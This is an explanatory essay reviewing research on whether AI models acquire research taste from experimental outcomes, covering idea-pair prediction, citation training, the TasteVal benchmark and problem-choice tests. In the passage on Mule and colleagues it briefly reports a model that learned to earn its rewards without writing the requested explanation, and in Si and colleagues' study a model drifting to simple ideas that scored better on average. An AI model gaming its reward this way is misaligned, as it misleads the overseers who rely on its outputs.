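Even independent, reliable lessons lose value as a field changes. In *You can't skip exploration*, Oliver Sourbut describes research taste as a kind of capital that researchers accumulate through experience. He says it depreciates, partly because research moves on and old intuitions stop working, and partly because people age, get distracted or become less sharp. He thinks taste lasts well in steady fields but can depreciate very fast in AI.

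A simple model treats taste as a stock, S, which gains e × x each year and loses δ × S. Here e is the learning per outcome, x is the number of outcomes per year, and δ is the yearly rate of loss. The stock stops growing when gains and losses are equal:

S = e × x / δ

Suppose, for illustration, that a system sees 1,000 independent outcomes a year, e is 1, and each lesson loses half its value every two years. That half-life makes δ about 0.347, so S levels off at about 2,900. S reaches half that level in two years and 94 per cent of it in eight. After that, another decade of outcomes at the same rate would mostly replace the value lost from earlier lessons.

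Outcomes from a long human career would lose even more of their value at the same half-life. For someone who finishes three projects a year, the 90 outcomes of a 30-year career would be worth only about 9 fresh ones, and a longer career would barely raise that total. If developers had collected the 3,990 effective outcomes evenly over the past ten years, those would be worth about 1,100 fresh ones. The person would then have to learn nearly 130 times as much from each outcome to keep up, instead of 44 times. In a fast-moving field, ageing therefore helps the AI system as long as its log is recent. If developers stop adding to the log, its value also halves every two years.

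Some lessons last much longer than others. Sourbut distinguishes general principles of exploration, which partly carry over between fields, from the detailed experience that lets a researcher recognize what is new or interesting in one field. A system could still learn from an old log to start with a simple baseline or to change one thing at a time, even if all the models in the log are obsolete. People probably keep such principles for a whole career too, so a two-year half-life underestimates how long some of their knowledge lasts.

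AI systems could also make taste depreciate faster. If they double the number of experiments and the field therefore moves twice as fast, x and δ both double and S stays the same. Scientists in that field would be worse off, because they would still finish three projects a year while their experience lost value twice as quickly.

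## Whether training on past results improves predictions

If models can learn judgment from research outcomes, training on old results should make them better at predicting new ones. In 2025 Wen and colleagues found that it did, at least for choosing the better of two machine learning ideas. Other groups have since trained models on citations, later publications and the results of ideas that AI agents tried out. Nearly all these models improved, which is good evidence that training on thousands of outcomes helps. Few of the studies varied the number of outcomes, so there is much less evidence that millions would help more.

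### Six thousand pairs of ideas

Wen and colleagues took their ideas from papers at leading conferences on language processing, machine learning, computer vision and robotics. A typical pair of ideas is two ways to jailbreak a model, that is, to trick it into answering requests it should refuse. The task is to predict which will work more often.

They built the pairs in four steps:

1. They collected papers that report experiments.
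2. A language model extracted the methods each paper compared and their scores, then described each method without giving away its results. For older methods it used the papers that had introduced them, because authors often describe their rivals briefly and unfairly.
3. They paired two methods only if the same paper had tested both, since different papers may use different data or settings.
4. They labelled the method that won on most of the paper's tests as the better one, and dropped ties and pairs with fewer than three tests.

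This gave them 6,000 pairs for training and 1,585 for testing. Every test pair includes at least one idea published after 1 June 2024, the date they give for GPT-4.1's knowledge cutoff. Sixteen students checked the test pairs against the papers, but nobody checked the training pairs. The share of wrong labels the students found fell from 11 per cent in the first round to 2.5 per cent in the fourth.

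The system could also look up papers published before the cut-off, which helped when it read summaries of whole papers but not when it read only abstracts. On 600 of the test pairs, untrained GPT-4.1 scored 42.0 per cent without any papers, 38.8 per cent with abstracts and 53.0 per cent with summaries of whole papers.

On the full test, GPT-4.1 with retrieval scored 51.9 per cent before fine-tuning and 77.0 per cent after. The test had 1,585 pairs, so chance alone could shift the second figure by only about two points either way. Training the model to write out its reasoning before answering didn't help. The researchers trained it on its own reasoning from questions it had answered correctly, and the score stayed around 48 per cent.

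The scoring method makes these figures hard to interpret. Language models often favour whichever option comes first, so Wen and colleagues asked about each pair in both orders and counted the answer as right only if the model chose the better idea both times. Random guessing on every question would score 25 per cent, so the untrained model's 52 per cent is above chance. If all its errors came from changing its answer with the order, it would have answered 76 per cent of the individual questions correctly. Some of the gain from training may therefore come from more consistent answers rather than better judgment.

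Pairs drawn from a single paper also pose a problem, because one of the two methods is often the authors' own and usually wins, so a model could do well by recognising it. The researchers checked for this and found that accuracy was similar whether the newer or the older idea had won. They also had a language model suggest hundreds of other possible shortcuts, such as preferring the more specialised idea, and tested 289 of them. The system scored 81 per cent on average when the shortcut pointed to the winner and 69 per cent when it pointed to the loser. It seems to use such features, but they don't explain most of its success.

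### Why some models learn more from the same pairs

GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, improved only from 45.0 to 53.7 per cent after training on the same 6,000 pairs, while GPT-4.1 gained 25 points. Wen and colleagues suspect that GPT-4.1 learned more because it reasons better and knows more recent research. GPT-3.5's knowledge ends in September 2021, almost three years before the newest test ideas. They also take its small gain as a sign that the pairs contain no trivial shortcut, since a weaker model could have learned that too. But the two models differ in both reasoning and knowledge, so the experiment can't show which matters more.

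Later studies suggest that up-to-date knowledge isn't the whole explanation. Tong and colleagues took two models of similar size, released within two months of each other, and trained them to predict which of two papers had more citations. Accuracy rose from 46.3 to 57.9 per cent for Meta's Llama 3.1 and from 50.2 to 76.6 per cent for Alibaba's Qwen2.5. After training on 720,341 pairs, Llama was still no more accurate than a model half its size from Alibaba's next generation that hadn't been trained on this task.

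How much can be learned from an outcome therefore depends heavily on the learner, so k, a person's advantage in learning from each outcome, has no single value. A developer might gain more by starting from a better model than by collecting ten times as many outcomes.

A small model trained on past results can predict better than a much larger one without such training. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) trained Qwen3, a model with 8 billion parameters, on 10,619 pairs of research ideas. The measured results came from public leaderboards, where researchers list the scores of competing methods. The trained model reached 77.1 per cent accuracy on new pairs, compared with 61.1 per cent for OpenAI's much larger GPT-5 without the training. Its best version scored 67.5 per cent on the test pairs from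 Wen and colleagues.

That advantage mostly disappeared in other fields. On 705 pairs from outside language processing, the best trained model scored 49.1 per cent and GPT-5 scored 46.0 per cent. The main test was also easier than forecasting, because its ideas came from the same years as the training ideas. The model with the highest score did much better when the newer idea won (84.9 per cent) than when the older one did (69.7 per cent). Newer ideas won far more often in its training data, so it may have learned to favour them.

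Mule and colleagues also tried to get models to explain their choices. One version learned to earn its rewards without writing any explanation. Another often gave an idea's being more recent as the reason for its choice, although the descriptions contained no dates.

### The comparison with experts

Wen and colleagues compared their system with 25 researchers on 45 test pairs from five topics in language processing. Two thirds of the researchers had published on their topic. Five researchers judged each pair, spending about nine minutes on it.

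| Who predicted | Right out of 45 | Score | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained system | 29 | 64.4 per cent | 50 to 77 |
| Best expert on each topic | 27 | 60.0 per cent | 46 to 73 |
| Majority vote of five experts | 22 | 48.9 per cent | 35 to 63 |

The system got seven more pairs right than the experts' majority vote. That difference would be statistically significant only if the experts were right on at most one pair that the system got wrong. If the system's errors were unrelated to the experts', we would expect about 8 such pairs, and about 15 that only the system got right. Coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in five.

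The system beat the best experts by only two pairs. But the comparison favors the experts, because the researchers picked the best one on each topic after seeing everyone's answers. With only 6 to 12 pairs per topic, the best expert may have been lucky.

The scoring was also stricter for the system, which had to answer correctly with each pair shown in both orders, while each expert gave one answer per pair. But unlike the system, the experts hadn't trained on thousands of labelled pairs. A fairer test of how well people learn would first let them practise on a few hundred pairs and see the answers.

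The test is better evidence that experts find this task hard than that the system beats them. The experts agreed with their group's majority 75 per cent of the time, which is weak evidence of a shared view of what works, because five people tossing coins would agree with their own majority 69 per cent of the time.

Predicting results seems to be hard in other sciences too. *SciPredict* tested predictions with 405 questions about the outcomes of recent experiments in physics, biology and chemistry. Human experts got about 20 per cent right, and AI models without special training got between 14 and 26 per cent.

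Wen and colleagues also tested their system on unpublished ideas, which it couldn't have seen in training. The ideas came from an earlier study, in which an AI agent and human researchers proposed new ways of prompting language models and experts spent an average of 103 hours trying out each one. The system predicted whether each idea would beat an existing method, and was right on 21 of 33, or 63.6 per cent, with an interval from 47 to 78 per cent. Wen and colleagues don't report how often the new ideas won. If they lost two thirds of the time, always predicting a loss would have been slightly more accurate than the system.

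The untrained models in these comparisons, such as OpenAI's o3, date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may benefit less from special training. On the citation test from Tong and colleagues, GPT-5.4 scored 81.6 per cent without it, about one percentage point below their best trained model.

### Learning what other scientists value

Few research choices lead to a clear benchmark score. Researchers have therefore used signals of how other scientists received the work to train models on a wider range of choices.

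Tong and colleagues trained models to predict which of two papers had been cited more. Training raised their best model's accuracy from 69.7 to 82.7 per cent, and the model did just as well on papers from 2025, which were newer than any in its training data. Its accuracy at predicting which of two conference submissions reviewers had scored higher also rose, from 76.8 to 88.5 per cent. It improved less on biology papers, a field missing from its training data, rising from 65.0 to 70.6 per cent. The models still improved when both papers in a pair came from the same researcher, so they hadn't just learned to recognise the topics of famous scientists.

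The team then trained a new model to propose several follow-ups to a paper, rewarding it for those that a citation-trained model expected to attract more citations. The new model's ideas beat those of its untrained version in 81.5 per cent of comparisons. Most of this improvement didn't depend on learning from citations, because the figure was 73.0 per cent when an ordinary model gave the rewards instead. The judges were AI models that the researchers had asked to predict citations, and nobody tried out the ideas.

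*LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) proposes training models on a related signal, the prestige of the journals where papers appeared. It reports that leading models without this training did little better than chance at judging work by that measure.

In *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether training helps models write research proposals that resemble later papers. They gave models a research question and some earlier papers, and trained them on 2,823 proposals reconstructed from 2024 machine-learning papers. An AI judge then scored how closely new proposals matched papers from 2025. After training, the largest model's score rose from 63.0 to 69.7 out of 100, and the two smaller models gained about three points each.

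Human experts compared the largest model's proposals with proposals based on real papers. They preferred each 25 times, with 10 ties. This is impressive for a small model, but each research question came from the published paper, so the model didn't have to choose the problem. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their score favours mainstream work, so a good idea that nobody pursued in 2025 would get a low score.

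*Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) argues that citations reflect authors' visibility and connections more than the quality of their work. Trehan and Chopra asked eight existing models, without further training, to choose what a project should do next. One option was a direction recommended by the project's authors, and the other was borrowed from a similar paper. The models chose the authors' direction, whichever option came first, on 45.0 to 67.5 per cent of 80 pairs.

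In a small pilot, people chose the authors' direction in 58 of 95 answers. Always picking the option worded more like the project's description would have matched the authors on 64 of the 80 pairs, more than any of the models did. Nobody had followed both directions to see which worked, so the authors' recommendation isn't necessarily the better choice, and a model that learned to agree with them perfectly could still have no better taste than they do.

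### Learning from ideas the model has tried

Measured results avoid some of these problems, and a model can produce its own by testing its ideas. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a system that turns written ideas into code, runs the experiments and returns the scores. Its two tasks were to improve a method for teaching a small model mathematics and to train a small language model faster.

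In one experiment, researchers trained a model by reinforcement learning, with each idea's score as the reward. On the mathematics problem, the model proposed 256 ideas in each of 40 rounds, or about 10,000 in all. The average score of its ideas rose from 25.3 to 34.3 per cent, counting failed experiments as zero, but the method it was supposed to improve scored 48.0 per cent. The score of the best idea in each round showed no clear upward trend.

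The model had learned to propose simple ideas, which earned higher rewards on average because the system often couldn't turn complicated ones into working code. On the language-model problem, two simple changes accounted for 51 of the 128 ideas in the first round and 119 of the 128 in the last.

This is a serious problem for teaching taste, because a scientist with one brilliant idea and nine failures may be more valuable than one with ten small improvements. A developer could reward the best idea in each batch instead of the average, but the model would then learn much from far fewer of its experiments.

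Using the results to guide a search worked better than training on them. Si and colleagues showed stronger models the ideas already tried, with their scores, and asked for new ones. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 69.4 per cent on the mathematics problem within 150 ideas, slightly above the best score by a student in a Stanford course on the same task. On the other problem, the search cut training time from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes, but the best human solution took 2.1 minutes. Two of the three models also stopped improving early.

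The search and the reinforcement learning used different models, so this isn't a clean comparison of the two methods. It does show that one model can learn less about finding good ideas from 10,000 measured outcomes than another learns from reading a few hundred.

### Does accuracy keep rising with more outcomes?

Researchers could find out whether a model learns more from a million outcomes than from ten thousand by training copies of it on different numbers of outcomes and testing them on the same new choices. Nobody seems to have done this for choosing between research ideas using measured results. In the closest experiment with measured results, *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict how a training run would continue after its first fifth.

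| Study | Signal | Largest amount of training data | Amounts compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Measured results | 6,000 pairs | One |
| Mule and colleagues | Measured results | 10,619 pairs | One |
| Wang and colleagues | Resemblance to later papers | 2,823 proposals | One |
| Tong and colleagues | Citations | 720,341 pairs | Progress during training, and two separate sets |
| Si and colleagues | Measured results | About 10,000 ideas | Progress during training |
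| Zhao and colleagues | Measured results | 8,727 runs | Four separate sets |

Wen and colleagues could fill much of this gap by repeating their training with 60 and 600 pairs. If accuracy was already close to 77 per cent with 600, the remaining pairs would have improved it very little.

Tong and colleagues report that accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of pairs, so each doubling added about the same number of points. If that pattern held from the first batch of 128 pairs to the end of the dataset, a rough calculation puts their best model's gain at about one point per doubling. At that rate, another five points would take about 30 times as much data, or more than 20 million pairs.

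The break-even rule counts every outcome equally, but on a logarithmic curve, going from 100,000 outcomes to a million improves accuracy only as much as going from 100 to 1,000. An AI that learns from far more outcomes than a person therefore has a much smaller lead in accuracy than in outcomes.

The curve also comes from tests during a single training run, when a model may be learning to answer consistently as well as to judge papers. In a second experiment, which avoids part of this problem, the same team trained separate copies of their models on only the 75,530 computer-science pairs, about a tenth of the full set. The table shows accuracy across all fields for four of these models.

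| Model | Untrained | Computer-science pairs only | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 58.1 | 68.9 | 77.3 |
| Qwen3, 30 billion | 69.7 | 76.4 | 82.7 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 58.2 | 79.6 | 79.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 63.5 | 81.8 | 81.5 |

The two Qwen3 models gained a lot from the additional pairs, but the larger Qwen2.5 models gained almost nothing. On computer-science papers, the eight models averaged 72.9 per cent with the smaller set and 74.2 per cent with the full one. Most of the 645,000 additional pairs were about physics, so this result doesn't show what ten times as many computer-science pairs would do. It does suggest that adding outcomes from other fields is a slow way to improve a model's judgment in a given field.

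Zhao and colleagues found that more data can even make predictions worse. A small model with 2 billion parameters, trained on fewer than 1,000 past runs, matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at predicting how the error would fall during ordinary training. On their skill score, 0 means a forecast is no better than assuming the last value will stay the same, and 1 means it is perfect. The small model's score rose from 0.58 to 0.69 on initial training runs and from 0.18 to 0.61 on fine-tuning runs.

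Predicting rewards during reinforcement learning was much harder. As the training set grew from 918 to 8,727 runs, the score of a model with 9 billion parameters fell from -0.08 to -0.64. Many of the added runs were ordinary training runs, which may have taught the model to expect smooth curves. A later model, trained differently on about as many runs, had some skill at predicting rewards, so having more runs probably wasn't harmful in itself.

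Past runs also helped a model that only read them. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol the three most similar runs from a database along with each question. Its error fell by about 10 per cent when the database held 17 runs, which could be chance, and by 39 per cent when it held 1,726. Access to past experiments also helped the model pick the best of several changes to a training setup, raising its success rate from 46 to 61 per cent.

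The larger database helped because it was more likely to contain a run similar to the one in question. If past outcomes generally help in this way, a million of them would be much more useful for choices that resemble earlier ones than for a research direction nobody has tried.

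## Choosing experiments and choosing problems

The best AI models now choose experiments at least as well as experts do when someone else has chosen the problem and results arrive within hours. They are much less impressive at choosing the problem themselves. This is roughly what we would expect if taste comes from seeing outcomes, since outcomes are much scarcer for problems than for experiments. But models could also be better at quick decisions for reasons that have little to do with how many outcomes they have seen.

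### Separating taste from coding

A model that does well on a research task may simply write better code. To rule this out in TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn split the work between two agents. The Researcher, the model under test, describes an experiment in words. The Coder, always Anthropic's Opus 4.8, writes the program, runs it and reports the results. The Coder isn't told whether it is working for a person or a model.

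Two more models check that the Researcher and the Coder keep to their roles. One reads each description and rejects it if it contains code or is so vague that the Coder would have to make research decisions. The other checks the Coder's reports for advice on what to try next. The Researcher can see how its solutions score on one set of data, but the final result comes from a second, hidden set.

The eight tasks include choosing text to train a language model on, modelling human preferences and making a model resist adversarial prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the details secret so that the answers don't end up in training data. Each attempt gets 40 hours of GPU time and 120 hours overall. They tested 20 models from 2023 to 2026, giving each model six attempts at each task.

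The 24 human experts had research experience related to their tasks and had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the field before they started, and couldn't use AI to design experiments or interpret results. An average of three experts attempted each task, and only the best attempt counted. This favors the experts, because the models' results are averaged over all their attempts.

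### How the compute multiplier works

Two attempts rarely end with the same score, so Jaffe and Sherburn calculate the compute multiplier at the lower of the two final scores. Suppose a naive solution scores 0 and the best expert finishes at 1. A model passes 1 after 20 hours and finishes at 1.5. The expert counts as having used all 40 hours, so the multiplier is 40/20, or 2. If the model had instead finished at 0.6, which the expert had passed after 4 hours, the multiplier would be 4/40, or 0.1.

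The lower-scoring attempt counts as 40 hours even if its last improvement came earlier. If the expert had reached a score of 1 after 30 hours and found nothing better in the remaining ten, comparing 30 hours with 20 would give a multiplier of 1.5 instead of 2. The rule therefore moves multipliers further from 1, whether they are above or below it. But one could argue that hours spent without improving should count, because the attempt wasted them.

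Jaffe and Sherburn take the geometric mean of a model's multipliers across the tasks, so a model with multipliers of 10 on one task and 0.5 on another averages about 2.2. Multipliers on single tasks often differ by orders of magnitude, and there are only eight tasks, so a different selection could have given quite a different average. This accounts for most of the uncertainty. Very weak models may never reach even the expert's first score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare them with GPT-4 and then convert the result.

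| Researcher | Compute multiplier | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| o1 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 | 0.70 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 1.01 |
| Best expert on each task | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Opus 5.0 | 1.29 | 1.11 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 1.13 |
| Fable 5.1 | 1.72 | 1.09 |
| Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.14 |

Opus 5.5 is the only model in the table whose 95 per cent interval lies entirely above 1. Its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's, most of which was salary.

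### Fast growth in efficiency, slow growth in scores

The compute multiplier of the leading models doubled about every 14 months until December 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2. Since then it has doubled every 3.0 months, with an interval from 1.7 to 5.0. But final scores doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no clear sign of speeding up.

The two trends can differ so much because later improvements are harder to find. Suppose the expert reaches 0.9 after 20 hours and needs another 20 hours to reach 1. A model that finishes at 0.9 gets a multiplier of 0.5, and one that finishes at 1 gets a multiplier of 1, so an 11 per cent better result doubles the multiplier.

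The table shows the same pattern. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, the final score roughly tripled and the multiplier rose ninefold. Between GPT-5.2 and Opus 5.5, the score rose by only 63 per cent, but the multiplier still rose eightfold. So some of the acceleration may reflect the shape of the experts' progress rather than a change in the models. A laboratory short of GPUs would still benefit from the whole multiplier, while one with plenty of GPUs that wants the best possible result would find Opus 5.5 about 14 per cent better than the best expert.

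### Noise, new methods and hidden scores

The best experts were more careful about chance than the models. In their first experiment they measured how much the score varied between identical runs, and later they ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to see whether a gain was real. It also tended to pack several training runs into one experiment, so it seldom abandoned an idea halfway. The experts usually changed one thing at a time. They proposed an average of 49 experiments per attempt and cancelled five, while Opus 5.5 proposed 24 and cancelled one or two.

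Jaffe and Sherburn also checked whether the models had come up with new ideas. They had Fable 5.0 search the literature and sort 540 of the models' final solutions into four groups, depending on whether the model had tuned a known recipe, combined published methods, modified a published method, or invented something. None counted as an invention, and neither did any of about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful tenth of attempts.

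The experts didn't invent anything either. They combined published methods in 72 per cent of their solutions, tuned a known recipe in 20 per cent and modified a method in 8 per cent. Combining known methods may be the sensible strategy with 40 hours on one GPU. The test shows that models can beat experts without inventing anything, but it doesn't show whether they could invent something if a problem required it.

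In ordinary research, people often have to decide for themselves what counts as progress. Jaffe and Sherburn imitated this by hiding the scoring rule in four of the tasks. The Researcher was told only that its solution would be scored. On these tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057. With so few tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts had the scoring rule, so the comparison is also unfair to the models.

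Both models nearly always built their own tests to replace the missing score. Opus 5.0 often used public data that matched its guess about the hidden data. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data, which often predicted the real score poorly. Hiding the rule roughly halved each model's efficiency, a loss equal to only about three months of progress at the recent pace.

### Guessing the result in advance

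A researcher who can predict how an experiment will turn out doesn't need to run it. AI ought to learn something close to this skill from a million logged experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn tested the skill on 1,173 experiments from 120 attempts at four of the tasks. The models read a description of each experiment, plus the earlier experiments in the same attempt and their scores, and predicted its score.

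The researchers measured errors relative to how much the score had typically changed from one experiment to the next. Always predicting the previous score gives an error of 0.608, and always predicting the best score so far gives 0.561. Even a perfect forecaster would have an error of at least 0.211, because identical experiments don't give identical results. The researchers worked this out by rerunning 24 of the experiments nine times each.

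The best models have an error of roughly 0.4, which closes about half the gap between 0.608 and 0.211. If the trend continues, models will have closed 90 per cent of the gap by October 2030. That is slow compared with an efficiency that doubles every three months. The two scales aren't directly comparable, but a single smooth curve fits the predictions fairly well, while a curve fitted to the compute multiplier has to bend sharply in December 2025. Models seem to have become much better at finding good solutions without becoming much better at predicting what will work.

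### The next step in a real investigation

TasteVal's tasks are artificial, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test on decisions its researchers had made. Anthropic looked through sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken a detour. Various Claude models were given the work up to that point and proposed a next step. A separate Claude, given the session's outcome, judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better.

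At moments Anthropic had chosen because the researcher went wrong, the judge preferred the suggestions of Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, to the researcher's next step 51 per cent of the time. By April 2026 Mythos Preview's suggestions were preferred 64 per cent of the time, give or take about eight points. On another 127 moments, when the researcher's next step had been a strong one, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time.

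Combining the two figures gives a rough idea of when a researcher should hand over the decision. If a share f of the researcher's steps are detours and the rest are strong, the model is better in this share of cases:

0.64 × f + 0.20 × (1 − f)

This reaches 50 per cent when f is about 0.68, so the model's suggestion is the better bet only if the researcher goes wrong more than about two thirds of the time. The 20 per cent figure covers several models, and Mythos Preview may have done better than that. Nobody tried the models' suggestions, so the judge knew how the researcher's step had turned out but had to guess what the model's would have led to.

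Agents do better when they can test many ideas against a clear score. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, gave agents the open AI safety problem of training a strong model using only supervision from a weaker one. According to Anthropic, two researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23 per cent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97 per cent, using a total of 800 hours and about $18,000 of computing. At ordinary hours, two people would work about 80 hours in a week, so the agents had around ten times as long. Their result also didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

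People chose this problem and decided how to score it. Wen, Qiu and colleagues hope agents will take over such well-specified problems and free people to work on vaguer, riskier ones.

### Which problems are worth choosing

The choice of problem is much harder to test, because nobody knows the right answer for years. TastyBench, the citation test that the leading models of late 2025 did badly on, was an early attempt to get around this delay. It used 38 papers from early 2024 about reinforcement learning for language models. Even when one model could read each paper's introduction and methods, its ranking had a correlation of only 0.525 with the citation-based ranking.

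All 38 papers were about the same narrow topic and had at least 20 citations, so the differences between them were fairly subtle. Nobody gave people the same test, so the results can't show whether a researcher would have done better than the models.

*IdeaTaste* compares models with whole fields instead of single papers. The models wrote over 90,000 proposals based on pre-2026 literature in four areas of AI research. Another model checked whether each human paper from 2026 matched any of the most similar proposals on its type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. Matches on unusual features counted for more. As a human baseline, the researchers matched the 2026 papers against each other. On average, the proposals reached 18 per cent of this baseline for their ideas and 26 per cent for the papers they cited. Scores levelled off well below the baseline even with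 up to 17 times as many proposals.

This probably overstates how far behind the models are. Researchers who published in August 2026 had seen the work that came out that spring, which the models had no access to. Several of the models are also small and cheap, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. When both chose their own topics, Meta's Llama 4 Scout, from April 2025, matched the human ideas in machine learning systems about three times as well as Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, from July 2026. If the score measured taste, and taste improved as models did, the newer model should have done better.

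Most of the proposals that matched no human paper were probably weaker, rather than good ideas that everyone had overlooked. When experts reviewed proposals and human papers without knowing which were which, the proposals came closest to the papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success. Proposals with ideas that no human paper shared did worst. However, experts are not very good at predicting which ideas will succeed.

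### Good designs for dull questions

Hall and Myers evaluated the choice of question separately from the choice of method in political science. They gave 19 models from OpenAI and Anthropic summaries of 22 papers by the political economist James Snyder, then asked each model 15 times to propose a study of American politics. This produced over 260 usable proposals. Doctoral students and AI graders compared these proposals with condensed versions of Snyder's highly cited papers, without knowing which were which. They judged which design would answer its question more convincingly, and which study would teach us more about something important.

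GPT-4's designs beat Snyder's only 9 per cent of the time. Early models mostly compared states that had adopted a policy with states that hadn't, which can't show that the policy caused the difference. From January 2026, models began looking for natural experiments, where chance or an arbitrary rule decides who gets a policy, and nearly all the new models beat Snyder on design. *测试揭示 AI 科研能力分化* ("Test reveals a split in AI's research abilities"; Yang, 2026) gives GPT-6.2 Astra a win rate of 93 per cent.

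On questions, however, no model from before 2026 won more than half the time, and no OpenAI model has done so since. Yang reports that only Anthropic's Fable 5.1 was clearly better than Snyder, and with 19 models in the test, one may have done that well by luck.

The choice of Snyder's papers probably exaggerates this contrast. Many are decades old, and political scientists now expect stronger evidence of cause and effect, so the models had weaker designs to beat. The papers are also among Snyder's most cited, so a model's average proposal was compared with questions that other researchers had already found interesting.

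Hall and Myers themselves point out a deeper problem, which is that the human graders did not consistently agree on which questions were better. If people can't agree on what makes a question good, a model has nothing definite to learn, however many examples it sees. Hall and Myers wonder whether we value a research question partly because a person came up with it.

However, disagreement among people can't explain every poor result. TASTE, the test of AI safety proposals from Anthropic, concentrates on pairs where experienced researchers tend to agree, and Fable 5 still fell well short of them. The test has only 92 pairs, so the model's score of 60 per cent could be off by about ten points, and it may have done hardly better than chance.

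*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a different kind of test, in which experts judged agents' answers to research questions that the experts had spent months answering themselves. The title states the conclusion, but the study covers only two papers. The experts also knew that an AI had written the answers, and they may have preferred their own approach.

### What caused the improvement

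The results broadly fit the idea that taste depends on the supply of outcomes, since models are strongest where outcomes are quick and plentiful and weakest where they are slow and scarce. But several other explanations predict much the same pattern.

The gains may be a by-product of general progress. Jaffe and Sherburn compared the compute multiplier with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI into one scale. The multiplier doubled with every 15.7 points on the index before GPT-5.2, and has doubled with every 4.6 points since.

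The best score on the index has risen steadily by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, the research group that publishes it. At that rate, a gain of 15.7 points takes thirteen and a half months, and a gain of 4.6 points takes about four. If taste had kept pace with general ability, it would still be doubling roughly once a year. The by-product explanation therefore needs another factor, such as the harder late improvements that inflate the multiplier, or a change in how developers train their models.

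There is some evidence for a change in training. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that AI progress had sped up on three of four measures, mainly in programming and mathematics. Developers have worked especially hard on these subjects, where a computer can easily check the answers. The fourth measure, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

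Training on checkable problems also gives a model a huge number of outcomes to learn from, but these outcomes show whether a program or a proof works, not whether a research idea was good. A model could learn from them to keep trying, read results closely and change course. In TasteVal, 43 per cent of Fable 5.1's attempts were still improving after 30 GPU-hours, compared with 21 per cent of GPT-5's. Older models such as o1 often got stuck adjusting the settings of their first solution. Such persistence would raise a model's score even if the model were no better at predicting which experiments would work.

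Longer reasoning helps too. Opus 5.0's compute multiplier more than doubled, from 0.58 at its low reasoning setting to 0.97 at medium and 1.29 at maximum. All three settings use the same trained model, so the gain can't come from learning from more outcomes. The intervals overlap, so the true effect could be much smaller. Forcing the model to think even longer, as in the test with 200,000 tokens between experiments, may have helped further.

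But reasoning wasn't the only cause, and the newer model itself had also improved. Even at its low reasoning setting, Opus 5.0 was nearly five times as efficient as Opus 4.5, which had a multiplier of 0.12 with a generous allowance for reasoning.

Another possibility is that TasteVal's tasks are unusually easy to make progress on. Scoring usually takes less than ten minutes, has little noise and gives the model an exact target, and every experiment fits on one GPU. This could explain why models look so much better on TasteVal than at choosing problems. It can't explain why later models did better than earlier ones, since they all attempted the same tasks.

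Some evidence fits poorly with the idea that models improved by learning from many research outcomes. A model that had learned from a million logged runs should be good at predicting results, but that skill has improved slowly. Because identical runs give different scores, it should also check for this variation, but Fable 5.1 seldom did. In political science, models became much better at designing studies without anyone carrying out the studies they proposed. They probably learned what a convincing design looks like from textbooks and papers, which explain it at length, whereas nobody has written comparable rules for finding a good question.

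*IdeaTaste* also fits the theory poorly, because its models matched people better on problems than on approaches. One explanation is that these models had to propose an approach without trying anything first, whereas the models in TasteVal could run an experiment, see the result and reconsider. The TasteVal models' strength may come more from using feedback than from their judgment before the first experiment.

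Anthropic doesn't claim to know what produces good judgment. It suggests that research taste may be one more ability that AI lacks for a while and then acquires, as happened with explaining jokes. But it also says that more data and computing power might never produce a great researcher's judgment. It considers such a stall unlikely because every ability it can measure has kept improving so far.

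A developer could settle part of the question by training some copies of a model on different numbers of research outcomes and others, for just as long, on unrelated problems with checkable answers. All the copies would attempt TasteVal's tasks with the same limit on reasoning. If the number of outcomes matters, the copies trained on research outcomes should outperform the others by more as that number rises.

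At Opus 5.5's average cost, six attempts at each of the eight tasks would come to about $13,500 per copy, not counting training. The results would be noisy, since in the extra-thinking test a gain of 38 per cent was too small to tell from chance. Eight tasks might be enough to detect a doubling, but a smaller effect would need more tasks. A similar experiment on strategic taste would be far more expensive, because each copy would have to carry out whole projects.

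## Whether small experiments predict large ones

The argument's last premise is that the lessons apply to the research choices that matter. In machine learning, this depends mainly on how well small runs predict large ones. For example, Karpathy's autoresearch agent got better results by halving the text per training step, because more steps then fit into its five-minute runs. A run that lasts for weeks already has plenty of steps, so the same edit might make it worse.

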